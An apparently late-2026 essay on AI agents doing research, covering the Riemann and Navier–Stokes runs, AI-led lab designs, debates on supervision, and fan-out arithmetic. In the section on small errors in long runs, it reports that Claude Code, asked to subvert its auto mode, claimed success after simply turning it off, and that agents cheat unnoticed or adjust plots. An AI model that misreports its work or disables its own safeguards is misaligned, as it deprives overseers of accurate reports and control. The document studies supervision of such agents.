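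| Navier–Stokes equations, September 2026 | OpenAI researchers, largely from a public list | The agents, about 10,000 of them | Lean, with outside mathematicians reviewing the written proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic | Alpöge set the direction, and Claude took over more of the work near the end | Several proof-checking programs, run by volunteers |

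The zeta function is a formula that encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the important points where the function equals zero lie on a single line. The Anthropic employee, who had no mathematical training, asked an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at proving the conjecture and left every mathematical choice to the model.

Claude failed at its original task, but according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Gusev and Bernal Neira say the model generated more than 600 initial ideas and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. Mathematicians then condensed the argument and checked it for gaps. Someone has since proved the same bounds by a different method.

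The run is a good example of supervision, although Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* fairly pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. A model started with an impossible assignment, divided up the work and came back with something achievable, as professors often have to do for their students. It helped that mathematicians had been trying to raise this bound for decades, so nobody needed to ask whether a higher one was worth having.

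OpenAI's run was far larger. Its agents proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. A fluid that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite, if a smooth outside force drives it. Whether solutions can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. According to Quanta Magazine, the prize problem allows an outside force as long as it is mathematically well behaved.

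According to OpenAI's account of the run, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra then needed 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. That is about three messages per agent per hour, so the agents presumably spent most of their time working rather than exchanging messages. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours* reports that the agents tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and used Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, to combine the promising ones. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

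OpenAI did not need much taste to choose Navier–Stokes. It had heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, so it set its agents to work on all the open ones and a few others. The agents used more than half of the 300 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes. With enough computing power, a group can try every problem on the list instead of deciding which one is ready to be solved. Most professors have to choose because a student can work on only one problem over several years, and that reason weakens as attempts become cheaper.

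Someone still has to write the list, and news of other researchers' progress may have affected when OpenAI began its run. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working towards the same result for about a year, with help from Claude and Codex. Buckmaster says OpenAI started after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says it investigated and ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts.

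The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had apparently been settled. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that, as of 21 November, the two had not released the numerical calculation that their 79-page paper depends on.

Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as that paper. The proof is the most famous of the three results and the one with the most human direction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the letter Alpöge published with the proof. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the project to the right place to try them on the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced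 me near the finish line".

He released 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, gives four reasons for full confidence in the proof:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's main mathematical library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
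- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly that statement.
- Several separate programs checked the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct, but people do not yet understand it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 25 November, the proof still had no full explanation for human readers, and the Clay Institute had not recognized it, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

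The Riemann proof is only limited evidence that the hardest problems still need a human guide, because it is one case and nobody has reported what Claude would have done without Alpöge. Torres cites Quanta's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, puts the October release at 706 significant results. By either count, models can now solve a large number of open problems with hardly any supervision once they are given the problem.

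### Systems that cast a model as the professor

In the runs so far, the agents mostly organized themselves. Some researchers have instead given one model the role of laboratory head.

Xu (2026), in *CosmoEvolve*, describes a virtual laboratory with one lead agent, called the principal investigator, and several student agents. In each round the lead agent gets a short summary of the laboratory's state. It includes the topic, the numbers of ideas, tasks, papers and reviews so far, and the last ten messages in the shared discussion. The lead agent may first look things up with tools that cannot change any files. It then picks one of six actions:

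- **Group meeting:** the students speak in turn, and each can read what the earlier speakers said.
- **Individual meeting:** the lead agent has a short exchange with one student.
- **Task assignment:** a student carries out a piece of work and reports back.
- **Paper request:** a student writes up its results.
- **Symposium:** two model reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10, and the average decides whether the laboratory accepts it.
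- **Wrap-up:** the laboratory votes on the accepted papers and ends the session.

The students can delegate too, each sending one subagent to explore the data and literature, another to plan, and a third to write and run the code. Only the coding subagent can change files, so a bad decision higher up cannot directly damage the work. The software calls a group meeting if it cannot read the lead agent's decision.

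After a session, the software looks for recurring mistakes and methods that worked, and turns them into up to three new instruction files that all the agents can use in the next session. This is a crude form of the experience a group builds up over years, and it spares the professor from writing the guidelines.

The lead agent decides the order of the work, unlike in systems that always go from idea to experiment to paper. But Xu's paper describes a design and does not measure the quality of the research it produces. One of the laboratory's stopping rules is a target number of accepted papers, and the laboratory's own models decide which papers to accept, so the target could be easy to reach.

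Long (2026) argues in *AI-Supervisor* that supervision can be automated. A few universities and companies control access to good supervisors, so most people with a research interest have nobody to guide them. Long says earlier systems automated the execution of research but left supervision, the hardest part, to an experienced human. The system is meant to provide that supervision to anyone who can state an interest in plain language.

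The system breaks supervision down into steps. Agents search the literature, including reviewers' published criticisms of earlier papers. They rerun the five leading methods to see whether the reported results hold up, and then test where each method fails. They trace each failure to a general cause and search other sciences for a solution. They record methods, test results and gaps in a shared database, where everything starts as unverified. A finding counts as verified only after a test or after several agents have corroborated it. If a proposed solution fails a checklist, the system reconsiders the direction of the project.

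This is a sensible account of how to find a project in machine learning, where a program can measure whether a method fails. It is less convincing on how to find a good project, because every method fails at something and most of these failures do not matter much. Long compares AI-Supervisor with seven other systems on eight features and finds that only AI-Supervisor has all eight, but Long chose the features. Agreement between agents may be weaker evidence than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about two independent votes.

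Xu and Long both add structure, while Gusev and Bernal Neira found that structure got in the way. They may all be right about the models they used, since a meeting schedule that keeps a weak agent on track could easily hold back a stronger one.

### From coordinating a run to leading a group

The case for AI-led groups goes roughly like this:

1. Models can already coordinate research. They divide up a problem, assign the parts, and collect and review the results.
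2. Besides coordinating, a professor mainly chooses problems and judges whether results are correct and worth having.
3. Choosing and judging research are no harder for a model to learn than doing it.
4. Therefore, once models can do a field's research, they can also lead a group in that field, or will be able to soon afterwards.

The mathematical runs are strong evidence that models can coordinate, but very little evidence about whether they can choose problems, because each run began with a problem that mathematicians had considered important for decades. The argument therefore has to assume that choosing and judging research are no harder to learn than doing it.

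Gusev and Bernal Neira give some reasons to believe that an AI can do the supervising too. Later models have usually overcome the limits that people measured in earlier ones. For example, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the research-level problems in the FrontierMath test in November 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a later, revised set in September 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that anyone who plans to remain the reviewer because agents cannot review is betting that this progress will stop.

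The human standard is also lower than professors might think. In controlled trials, peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted in a manuscript, and reviewers of the same paper agree only weakly with each other. Most research consists of small steps from published work, so a model that has read the whole literature may find enough reasonable next steps there without the taste needed to pick out a revolutionary problem.

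The main reason for doubt is that models get slower and less clear feedback on their choice of problems than on their proofs. A model can find out within hours whether a proof passes Lean, but it may take years to learn whether a problem was worth choosing, and even then people disagree. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test. Importance can't be definitely tested. Gusev and Bernal Neira themselves suggest checking a model's judgement of importance against later outcomes, such as whether anyone used the result. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

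People also seem to learn judgement last. Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that experienced researchers have rarely taught it directly, and that students pick it up over years of smaller tasks under someone who already has it. If so, models probably have much less written material to learn from about choosing problems than about solving them. The experts described this gap between solving problems and choosing them when they told Schwartz that Claude's work in their fields was technically sound but not very interesting.

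In formal mathematics, a model can already lead a group if people supply the problem, as in the second Fermat run. The premise about choosing problems does not matter in that case. Where the model also picks the problems, the best evidence is Gusev and Bernal Neira's 1,699 pages, but the value of those pages depends on a review that had barely begun.

Gusev and Bernal Neira expect agents to move far ahead of people in some fields, but they do not want to leave research to the agents. They want fields to train more people, because someone has to notice when all the models share a mistake, decide where the work should go and ask whether a correct result is too dangerous to release. They admit that agents may take over these roles too, and they cannot yet say what people would do then.

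## The view that agents will keep needing close human supervision

Several of the sceptics use agents in their own research, and some build them. They agree that agents can do a large share of the work. Some doubt the work will be any good unless a person watches closely, and others think "students" is the wrong word for agents.

### Research without a score

Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) give one reason for doubt in *pAI/MSc*, Memo 160 of MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. They argue that many recent successes with agents depended on favourable conditions: a bounded domain, short evaluation loops and automatic objectives.

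Their main example, AutoResearch, has all three. An agent tries to improve how a language model trains and may edit only one file. Each training run lasts at most five minutes, and a program then measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. At that rate the agent gets almost 300 scores a day without anyone having to read anything.

All three conditions hold less well in academic research, particularly in theory. The search is open-ended, and it can take years to see that a result is significant. No quick score captures novelty, correctness and long-run value together, and researchers can easily game a metric once it becomes a target. Abdelmoneum and colleagues think a program can often check a single step but cannot yet reliably score the value of a whole project.

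They built their own system, pAI/MSc, with this limit in mind. Its 23 specialist agents turn a hypothesis into a draft paper through a literature review, proofs and experiments. A reviewing agent checks for five faults, including unfinished sections, missing results and claims without evidence. Any one of these caps the paper's score at 4, while a paper close to publication gets 8 or more. A paper could avoid all five faults and still be wrong or repeat a known result, so the system leaves a person to judge novelty and correctness.

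These sceptics still aim to keep supervision light, though. Their goal is to get from a strong hypothesis to a serious paper with at most ten "steers", or deliberate interventions by the researcher. A student who meets a professor every week has about fifty meetings a year, so if pAI/MSc reached its goal, it would need less of the professor's attention than a student does. Counting the steers is still future work. The memo's baseline for current systems matches Anthropic's count of the messages behind Schwartz's paper, but most of those messages were presumably automatic, so the baseline overstates the remaining task.

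The best reply is that agents have since produced a lot of theoretical work without such scores. In May 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers gave GPT-5.5 Pro several research questions that interested him. In *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, Haggstrom (2026) judged the result very close to a passable, independently written PhD dissertation. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Lipton's *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026).

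Lipton is not impressed by the number of manuscripts agents produce. Nearly fifty years ago, he and two colleagues argued that a proof becomes part of mathematics through a social process in which other people criticize it, absorb it and build on it. He thinks posting a result doesn't submit it to that process, and that people won't be able to keep up with so many manuscripts and pick out what matters. This objection becomes stronger as agents produce more work.

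The October release also met some of the memo's conditions, because each problem was already clearly stated and the agents knew what would count as a solution. Gusev and Bernal Neira's papers are a better counterexample, since nobody supplied the problems, but people have reviewed only part of them. So agents can do research without a score, but nobody yet knows how good most of it is.

*Agentic Auto-Research is Fuzz Testing* (2026) treats weak feedback as an engineering problem. It starts from the premise that agents can generate experiments faster than researchers can validate them, and it proposes a remedy based on fuzzing, a software testing method in which a program tries many inputs and uses the results to choose the next ones. An agent could search the same way if it got frequent signals of progress instead of only a verdict at the end. Someone would still have to define the research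 problem within which the agent searches.

Professors also choose problems without a score to guide them. The three conditions explain well why agents succeeded first where they did, but they are less useful for predicting where agents' progress will stop.

### Small errors in long runs

Trevor, an AI safety researcher, makes a different argument in *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed research agenda on how people can follow and steer agents' work. The agenda distinguishes research with a defined goal, such as writing a program that has to pass its tests, from research with only a general direction, such as a scientist trying to find out why a result seems wrong. A person can judge the first kind by its output.

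In the second case the person also has to know which paths the agents explored, which they dropped and why. One bad early decision can invalidate all the work that depends on it, and the mistake gets harder to trace as more work is built on it.

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions in a run, and each has a 1% chance of being an error that would go unnoticed without review. If the errors are independent, 63% of unreviewed runs will contain at least one. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors reduces that share to about 10%.

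Trevor reports that researchers already have trouble managing "just a handful of agents" and fail to notice when the agents cheat. In one safety experiment, Trevor asked Claude Code to find ways to subvert its own auto mode. Claude reported a success, and Trevor told it to refine the attack. Trevor didn't become suspicious until a few turns later, then searched the long conversation and discovered that Claude had simply turned auto mode off.

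Trevor also admits to often accepting one of the agent's suggested next steps instead of typing a new one. This small habit blurs the line between a human-led group and an AI-led one, because a professor who always did this would formally choose the research, but only from options the agent had selected.

A commenter who studies the inner workings of models reports similar problems. Agents fall back on the field's standard techniques, and about 25% of the time the commenter has to send them back to the project's own notes. They also rush to larger experiments before anyone understands the small ones, and they turn single findings into general rules that later work relies on. Telling them to report only the data, without interpretation, helped.

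This evidence comes from a few users' experience, without a controlled comparison. A broader survey, *AI for Auto-Research*, similarly concludes that more automation can hide failures without removing them, so the most credible way to use agents is under human direction.

Another commenter objected that much of the agenda focuses on the failures of current models, and that tools built around such failures soon go out of date. The commenter asked why anyone would need special tools to guide agents that had taste and followed their instructions faithfully, and added that departing from the original goal can be the whole point of research when the researcher finds something more important.

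Trevor answered that the aim is to learn what makes guidance work, which should outlast any particular tool. Trevor added that nobody would hire a human researcher and then leave them unchecked for months or years. Trevor conceded that the argument is weaker if an agent is as capable and well-intentioned as a person, but doesn't expect such agents soon and thinks we have no way to tell when they have arrived.

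That last point is the strongest part of the case for close supervision. A professor learns to trust a student by watching the same person succeed at harder and harder tasks. A lab can keep a similar record for a model, but when a new model replaces it, the lab has to decide how much of that record still applies.

None of this requires a person to read everything. A third commenter compared the supervisor to the editor of a leading journal, who cannot study every experiment in equal depth and relies on signals to decide where to look. The commenter also warned against treating every deviation as a fault, because new theories often begin with anomalies.

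### What a student gets from a professor

In autumn 1985, Michael Sipser gave his new graduate student Lance Fortnow a messy handwritten proof to read. Fortnow spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He says he only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

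An agent could follow Sipser's correction as soon as someone added "explain the intuition" to its instructions, and its next summary would be better. But Sipser was training someone who would later have students of his own. He wasn't after a better summary, which he presumably knew where to find.

Students also become independent, so some of the time a professor spends on them reduces the supervision they need later. An agent improves mainly when a company releases a new model, which may happen sooner than a student would make the same progress. But the professor's effort contributes very little to that improvement, and every other professor gets it too.

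A student, unlike an AI agent, can also answer for the work. Abdelmoneum and colleagues leave "owning the claims" to the human researcher. Brune and van Erven (2026) write in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, a draft for Dutch mathematicians, that humans must remain responsible for understanding a result, judging its value and standing behind it. The difference is smaller for beginners than for senior students, because the professor already answers for a beginner's papers.

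Supervising undergraduates is partly teaching, so a comparison that counts only the work they deliver leaves out part of the purpose. Juan Carlos Fernandez del Castillo, a PhD student in biophysics at Harvard, makes this objection to Schwartz in *How (Not) to Meet the AI Moment* (2026). He says Schwartz's model treats graduate students as "simply labor", with the drawbacks of needing food and sleep and learning slowly. He wants professors to affirm that the years students need to develop are not wasted.

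The reply is that the forecast is about research, not education. A company laboratory has no duty to teach, so an agent that does a student's work, with as much supervision as a student needs, is enough like a student for its purposes. Fernandez del Castillo accepts that agents can now replace undergraduate researchers on coding and theory projects, but he finds it hard to see why a professor who wanted to replace them should work at a university.

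Some instructors told an MIT committee (2026) that they were thinking of using agents as research assistants instead of hiring undergraduates. The committee spent five months studying AI in teaching and research training. Its report, which Fernandez del Castillo links to, lists undergraduate research placements among the foundations of an MIT education that AI is upending. This is bad news for anyone who cares about teaching, but it is also a sign that the human-led forecast is coming true.

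### Where future supervisors would come from

Fernandez del Castillo thinks only a handful of people could check Claude on particle physics as well as Schwartz did. He contrasts this best case, in which an expert had weeks to go through every output, with the typical case, in which people use AI without understanding the details.

The worry is that the best case uses up something it does not replace:

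1. People learn to judge research by doing years of smaller projects under someone who already can.
2. Agents do those smaller projects faster and more cheaply.
3. Professors therefore take on fewer beginners, or the beginners hand their own projects to agents.
4. Fewer people can then supervise, while the agents produce more work to check.

If a field took on fewer beginners, the resulting shortage of supervisors would take a long time to notice. If supervisors train for ten years and then work for thirty, a field that halved its intake today would have the same number of supervisors for the first ten years. The number would then fall each year by about 1.7% of the original total, and would be down by a sixth after twenty years. Beginners recruited at that point would need another ten years of training.

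Some evidence supports the third step. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) examined nearly all US science and engineering doctoral dissertations from 2019 to 2026. They found AI-generated writing in no dissertations from before 2023 and in 29% of those from 2026. Graduates whose dissertations contained it were less likely to go into academic research, and more likely to go into industry, than others from the same programme and year.

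Gross and colleagues conclude that AI seems to be displacing part of the work through which scientists develop expertise. This is plausible for writing, which forces people to work out what they think. The career pattern is weaker evidence, because students who already planned to leave academia may have had less reason to polish a dissertation by hand. Students who use a model to write up an experiment may also still have done the experiment themselves.

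Some young researchers are leaving academia for reasons that have little to do with how well they were trained. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, siddevic, a new PhD in theoretical computer science, says that uncertainty about AI and the falling value of papers contributed to a decision not to take a postdoc. Bessis (2026) says in *Beyond the theorem economy* that many younger mathematicians are joining AI companies. Undergraduates who had hoped for academic careers have been asking Lozano-Robledo (2026) for guidance, and in *What should we tell our students?* he advises them to stay calm and keep studying mathematics.

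András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, offers a good reply in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants people to remain able to understand and explore mathematics, but he doesn't want to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Fortnow's story supports him, because Sipser asked Fortnow to read another person's proof, which didn't require an unsolved problem. There are now more unread proofs than ever.

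Training could therefore survive even if agents did all the new student-sized projects, but it would be harder to fund. Research grants can now pay for a student's education because the student also produces research. If an agent could produce the same research for much less money, that reason for funding students would disappear, and universities or governments would have to pay for training for its own sake.

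There may be good reason to expect that agents will keep needing close human supervision. In a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) says the AI systems he works with already produce beautiful new ideas, and he expects researchers to know what it feels like to be unable to keep up. He concludes that mathematics needs more people. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes a British report that also expects human expertise to remain essential for finding promising questions and assessing whether AI-generated results are reliable.

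Models may be able to supervise before the shortage arrives, as a believer in AI-led groups could argue, and then the shortage wouldn't matter. But a field that stops training people on that assumption will have trouble reversing course if the models turn out to all miss the same problems.

### A smaller group

Daniel Lemire, an expert on software performance, has almost the opposite view of what agents can do, but he also rejects the picture of a professor with a roomful of students. His *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming* (2026) starts from Thore Husfeldt's talk "The Collapse of the Proof Economy". According to Lemire, a key part of Husfeldt's model is how AI affects the way science uses its funding.

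Under the familiar system, a professor, Alice, describes a feasible and interesting research programme and gets funding for, say, five years. She spends most of the money on people, mainly graduate students, who carry out the plan. Lemire dates this system to about the 1970s and thinks it has done poorly at creating knowledge, though he offers no measurements. With AI, if the plan is any good, Alice can use it as the prompt and the AI can carry it out.

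From this model, Lemire predicts that more discoveries will come from one person using AI, that smaller teams will outcompete larger ones, and that access to the best models will matter far more than access to many well-paid students. He allows that the total number of researchers could grow if demand for research grows, but research would then have to become much broader. Sahai's prediction could also hold, since a field could have more researchers in smaller groups.

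This is consistent with the human-led forecast, since Alice working alone with her agents is a human-led agent group with one human in it. If Lemire is right, the large human laboratory would disappear, and possibly most of the managing would too. If Alice hands over the plan and gets back the results, it makes little difference to her whether one agent or ten thousand did the work. She would choose the problem and judge the result, but a model would coordinate the agents, so she would not be managing them as she would manage students.

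The argument depends heavily on the plan staying right once the research is under way. In December 2025, no model could write Schwartz's paper from a single prompt. Nine months later, Gusev and Bernal Neira got many drafts from a broad prompt, which suggests that Lemire is right about the direction of change. But a five-year plan is often wrong by the second year. When the research has only a direction, as in Trevor's second kind of case, much of the value may come from how Alice changes the plan.

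The projects so far do not clearly favour small teams. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and no human co-author, and Gusev and Bernal Neira worked as a pair. But Schwartz needed 19 collaborators for his 36 manuscripts, partly because he couldn't judge what mattered outside physics, and Axiom's classification project lists 31 contributors. Teams may shrink within a field but still be large for projects that span several.

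Lemire points out that his prediction will also be hard to test by counting authors, because he thinks the research paper has become meaningless. He does not say how Alice learned to write a good plan. She may well have learned as a graduate student, and he expects professors to stop hiring graduate students.

### What each doubt would rule out

These sceptics disagree with different parts of the forecasts, so no single result could answer all of them.

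| Doubt | Who raises it | What it denies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet | Abdelmoneum and colleagues; Trevor | That current agents can work with little steering | Agents that finish good papers with very few interventions |
| Not in most fields | Follows from the three conditions in CBMM Memo 160 | That success on problems with quick, automatic scores will carry over to the rest of research | Agents that do well where results take months to arrive or experts have to judge them |
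| Not a good description | Fernandez del Castillo; Lemire | That the relationship resembles a professor's with students | Groups in which people supervise agents much as they do students, and keep training students too |

Abdelmoneum and colleagues belong in the first row. They write that their project is not about automating the whole path from idea to article, or about having AI come up with the idea, but they add the footnote "Yet" to both statements.

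Brune and van Erven do not fit in the table because they argue for what should happen rather than predict what will, so better agents could not prove them wrong. A university could accept that a model supervises research well and still require a person to understand the result before anyone publishes it. That rule would limit the agents to the pace at which people can read their results.

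## How many agents one person can direct

Hall wants each scholar to direct dozens of agents, while Trevor finds that researchers have trouble directing a handful. The two may still agree about how good the agents are, because the number one person can direct also depends on how much attention each agent needs. Computer scientists worked out the basic arithmetic for robots more than twenty years ago.

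### The fan-out formula

In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed two quantities for measuring how much of an operator's attention a robot takes up. Neglect time is how long the robot keeps making acceptable progress while the operator ignores it. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time the operator then needs to get it going again. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at once:

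fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort = neglect time / interaction effort + 1

For AI agents, that is unattended working time divided by attention time, plus one.

Suppose an agent works alone for 240 minutes and then needs 20 minutes of attention from a researcher, who reads its report, corrects it and sets the next task. The fan-out is 240/20 + 1 = 13. After setting the first agent's next task, the researcher spends 240 minutes on the other 12 agents and returns just as the first one runs out of work. If each agent needs 60 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 240/60 + 1 = 5.

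The "+1" stands for the agent the researcher is currently dealing with. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* (2004) that some machines keep working while a person attends to them, as a car does when the driver steers, and others stop, as a factory robot does while someone sets it up. Most research agents are like the factory robot, because they wait while the researcher reads. With 13 agents, 12 are therefore working at any time and one is waiting.

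Making agents run longer may not raise fan-out, because it can also increase the attention they need. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can work for a long time if its instructions are in formal logic, but writing them could take so long that the operator gains nothing. They also count the time people spend reprogramming a robot as attention. By that standard, Peng's dozens of agents took more attention than just the few messages he sent during the Fermat run, because he and his colleagues had first built a platform for them.

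Applied to human students, the formula gives most of the mentors at Michigan State a fan-out of 8 to 40, because they spent an hour for every 8 to 40 hours of a student's work. Few professors could supervise 40 undergraduates without help, and the University of Washington laboratory used four graduate mentors for 14 undergraduates. The formula's estimate would be too high even for a professor who didn't also have to teach and apply for grants.

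### Queues, switching and trust

One reason is that agents do not finish at regular intervals. Suppose 240 and 20 minutes are averages, and actual times vary randomly around them (exponentially, a standard assumption in queueing theory). A researcher with 13 agents then has about 10 at work at any moment, not 12. An agent waits an average of 48 minutes for its 20 minutes of attention, even though the researcher is idle 15% of the time.

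Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula for people who control several drones:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four drones. When they included waiting, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was going on. Even when the drones needed a person only for exceptions, unnoticed problems still reduced the prediction by 36%. They also cite studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the first example, a researcher who stayed below that level could direct 9 agents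 instead of 13.

Waiting for a person's attention matters less for research agents than for drones. A drone may miss its target while it waits, but a research agent that has stopped can wait until morning with almost no harm. Unnoticed problems could easily matter more for research agents, because an agent that has gone wrong often keeps working. For example, Claude had written a whole draft before Schwartz noticed that it was adjusting the plots.

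Switching between agents also takes time. Olsen and Goodrich divide the operator's effort into choosing which robot to help, finding out its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. The first two steps take longer as the number of robots grows. Olsen and Goodrich think finding out a robot's situation is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

Olsen and Wood used a game to measure how many robots one person could keep moving. Eight people at a time competed for cash prizes, each using 18 robots to search a simulated maze. Players kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle. They kept 5.1 moving when the robots could plan a path around nearby obstacles, and 9.1 when the maze also had fewer obstacles. Another test changed only the robots' speed. Players kept 4.4 robots of one type moving at the slowest speed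 and 1.6 at the fastest, but each robot took about 40% more effort when there were 4.4 than when there were 1.6, which Olsen and Wood attributed to monitoring the robots and switching between them.

Switching is probably harder in research, because a researcher can't see at a glance where an agent is in a derivation, as an operator can with a robot in a maze. If a researcher needs 10 minutes to remember what an agent was doing before giving it 20 minutes of useful attention, the fan-out falls from 13 to 9. Matsen Group describes a tool that should help. It scans a project's code and task lists and builds a dashboard, so that Matsen and a new agent can start from the current state of the work.

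The formula also assumes that people leave an agent alone for as long as it can work. Olsen and Wood initially measured neglect time by setting a robot a goal and waiting until it got stuck. These measurements were much too high, because real users stepped in earlier, when they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust the robot. Similarly, the 20-hour session that Zimmer and colleagues report shows how long an agent can run, but a careful researcher might want to step in much sooner.

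### When results arrive faster than anyone can check them

Someone has to check each research result, whereas a robot in a maze has clearly either found its target or not. If ten agents each deliver one result a day and each result takes 1.5 hours to check, a day's results take 15 hours to check. A researcher who does nothing else for eight hours a day gets through about five, so the backlog grows by almost five a day. After 20 working days, about 93 results are unchecked, and clearing them would take another 140 hours.

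Such a researcher can keep up with five agents at most, and only by doing nothing else. Better agents make the problem worse if they deliver more results and each result takes just as long to check. Gusev and Bernal Neira, whose agents produced enough in a few weeks to take months to read, say that they could have ignored noise, "but this output merits review". They add that scientific publishing assumes an author has checked the work before reviewers see it. That assumption fails if a researcher produces more than they can read.

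The researcher can run fewer agents, check only a sample of the results, or find a quicker check. If a program did most of the checking and left the researcher five minutes per result, ten agents would take only 50 minutes of the researcher's day. The number of agents one person can direct therefore depends heavily on how far that person can trust the quicker checks.

Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

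This is less alarming than the example with ten agents, but the survey was about AI in general. Many of the scientists presumably used a chatbot for one task at a time and could stop asking questions when they had enough to read. The percentage also leaves out anyone for whom AI saved no net time, including people who spent all the time it saved on checking its output.

### A ceiling on the speed-up

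Even with unlimited agents, the part of the work that people still do limits how much faster research can go. If a share *h* of the original hours stays human and agents do the rest *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share of the work that stays human | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Agents that take no time |
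|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

A person who runs several projects at once is still limited by the hours each project needs from them. If a project used to take 100 hours and still needs 20 hours from a person, that person can finish at most five projects in the time that one used to take. The 9-to-17-fold saving in Schwartz's own hours is a limit of this kind, and a faster model would raise it only if the model also needed less of his time.

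The human share of the work can shrink. Once Schwartz had found problems where matching digits confirmed the answer, he had less to check himself. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a theoretical argument that human effort will stay proportional to how much of the work is new, however capable agents become. If that is right, routine work could speed up enormously, while the speedup for original work could reach a limit quite soon.

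OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and hold back progress. Computing power also limits progress, because an experiment that needs a thousand processors for a week takes a week whether a person or an agent designed it.

The best estimate of an actual speed-up is for a different company, Anthropic. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of the increase, but this was not a controlled experiment. The speed-up would be about the same if half the work took no time and the other half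 took as long as before.

### OpenAI's two measurements

OpenAI has published the most detailed data on how many agents researchers use. It released the first set in September 2026 and the second in November. In September it also said that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The November figures below come from The Rundown AI and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

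| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time for each researcher's workday, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Value of one day's use, median researcher | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Value of one day's use, researcher at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |

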